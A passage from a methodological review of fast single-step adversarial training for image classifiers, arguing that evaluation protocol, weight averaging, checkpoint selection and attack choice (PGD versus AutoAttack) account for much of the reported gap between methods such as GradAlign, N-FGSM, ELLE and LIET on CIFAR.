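In most of these comparisons, the choice of protocol matters more than the penalty. GradAlign's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 44.54% in its original evaluation, 43.76% when Niu and colleagues reran it, 42.49% when Teymourian and colleagues did, and 47.99% in the benchmark. The first three evaluations used nearly the same network, and the fourth used a closely related one. The results span 5.5 points, more than twice the largest gain over N-FGSM in the benchmark.

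Weight averaging probably explains much of the higher benchmark figure. Pan and Yao trained PGD with and without averaging, and averaging raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.44% to 26.90% on CIFAR-100. Multi-step PGD is more accurate than single-step GradAlign when both use averaging. But GradAlign with averaging beats PGD without it by more than three points on either dataset, so comparing those two would wrongly suggest that single-step training had overtaken multi-step training.

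The apparent benefit of a penalty depends on how the checkpoint is chosen. Without early stopping, GradAlign's lead over plain FGSM training was almost 48 points under PGD-50-10. In the benchmark, its lead under AutoAttack was 10.7 points, because the benchmark could use an averaged checkpoint from plain FGSM training that had 37.28% accuracy. Results at the end of training are better evidence about stability, but a careful user would get something closer to the best-checkpoint results.

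Selection by PGD-10 can also mislead, as the failed ELLE run showed. One of Pan's collapsed runs had 59% accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images but only 26% under PGD-50 on test images. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation images, but training never used them, and the two figures come from attacks of different lengths. Gradient masking is a simpler explanation. Running PGD-50 on the validation images would show which explanation is right.

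The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking of healthy networks. In the benchmark, LIET scored 1.8 points higher than averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50, but 0.5 points lower under AutoAttack. Most of the gaps between the better fast methods are smaller than this 2.3-point shift. The comparison of IGR, CURE and GradAlign used only PGD, which is another reason to treat it as provisional.

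The evidence is also limited in scale. Most of these experiments used 18-layer networks, and none compared penalties on the full ImageNet dataset. A larger network has more capacity to satisfy a penalty without losing clean accuracy, but it may also be able to satisfy it in more ways that do not improve robustness. The available results do not show which effect is stronger.

The newer comparisons, the benchmark and the SORA study, also leave out IGR, CURE, LLR and LogitAlign. For IGR and CURE, the best side-by-side evidence in single-step training is still the 2020 table, which is based on 1,000 test images.
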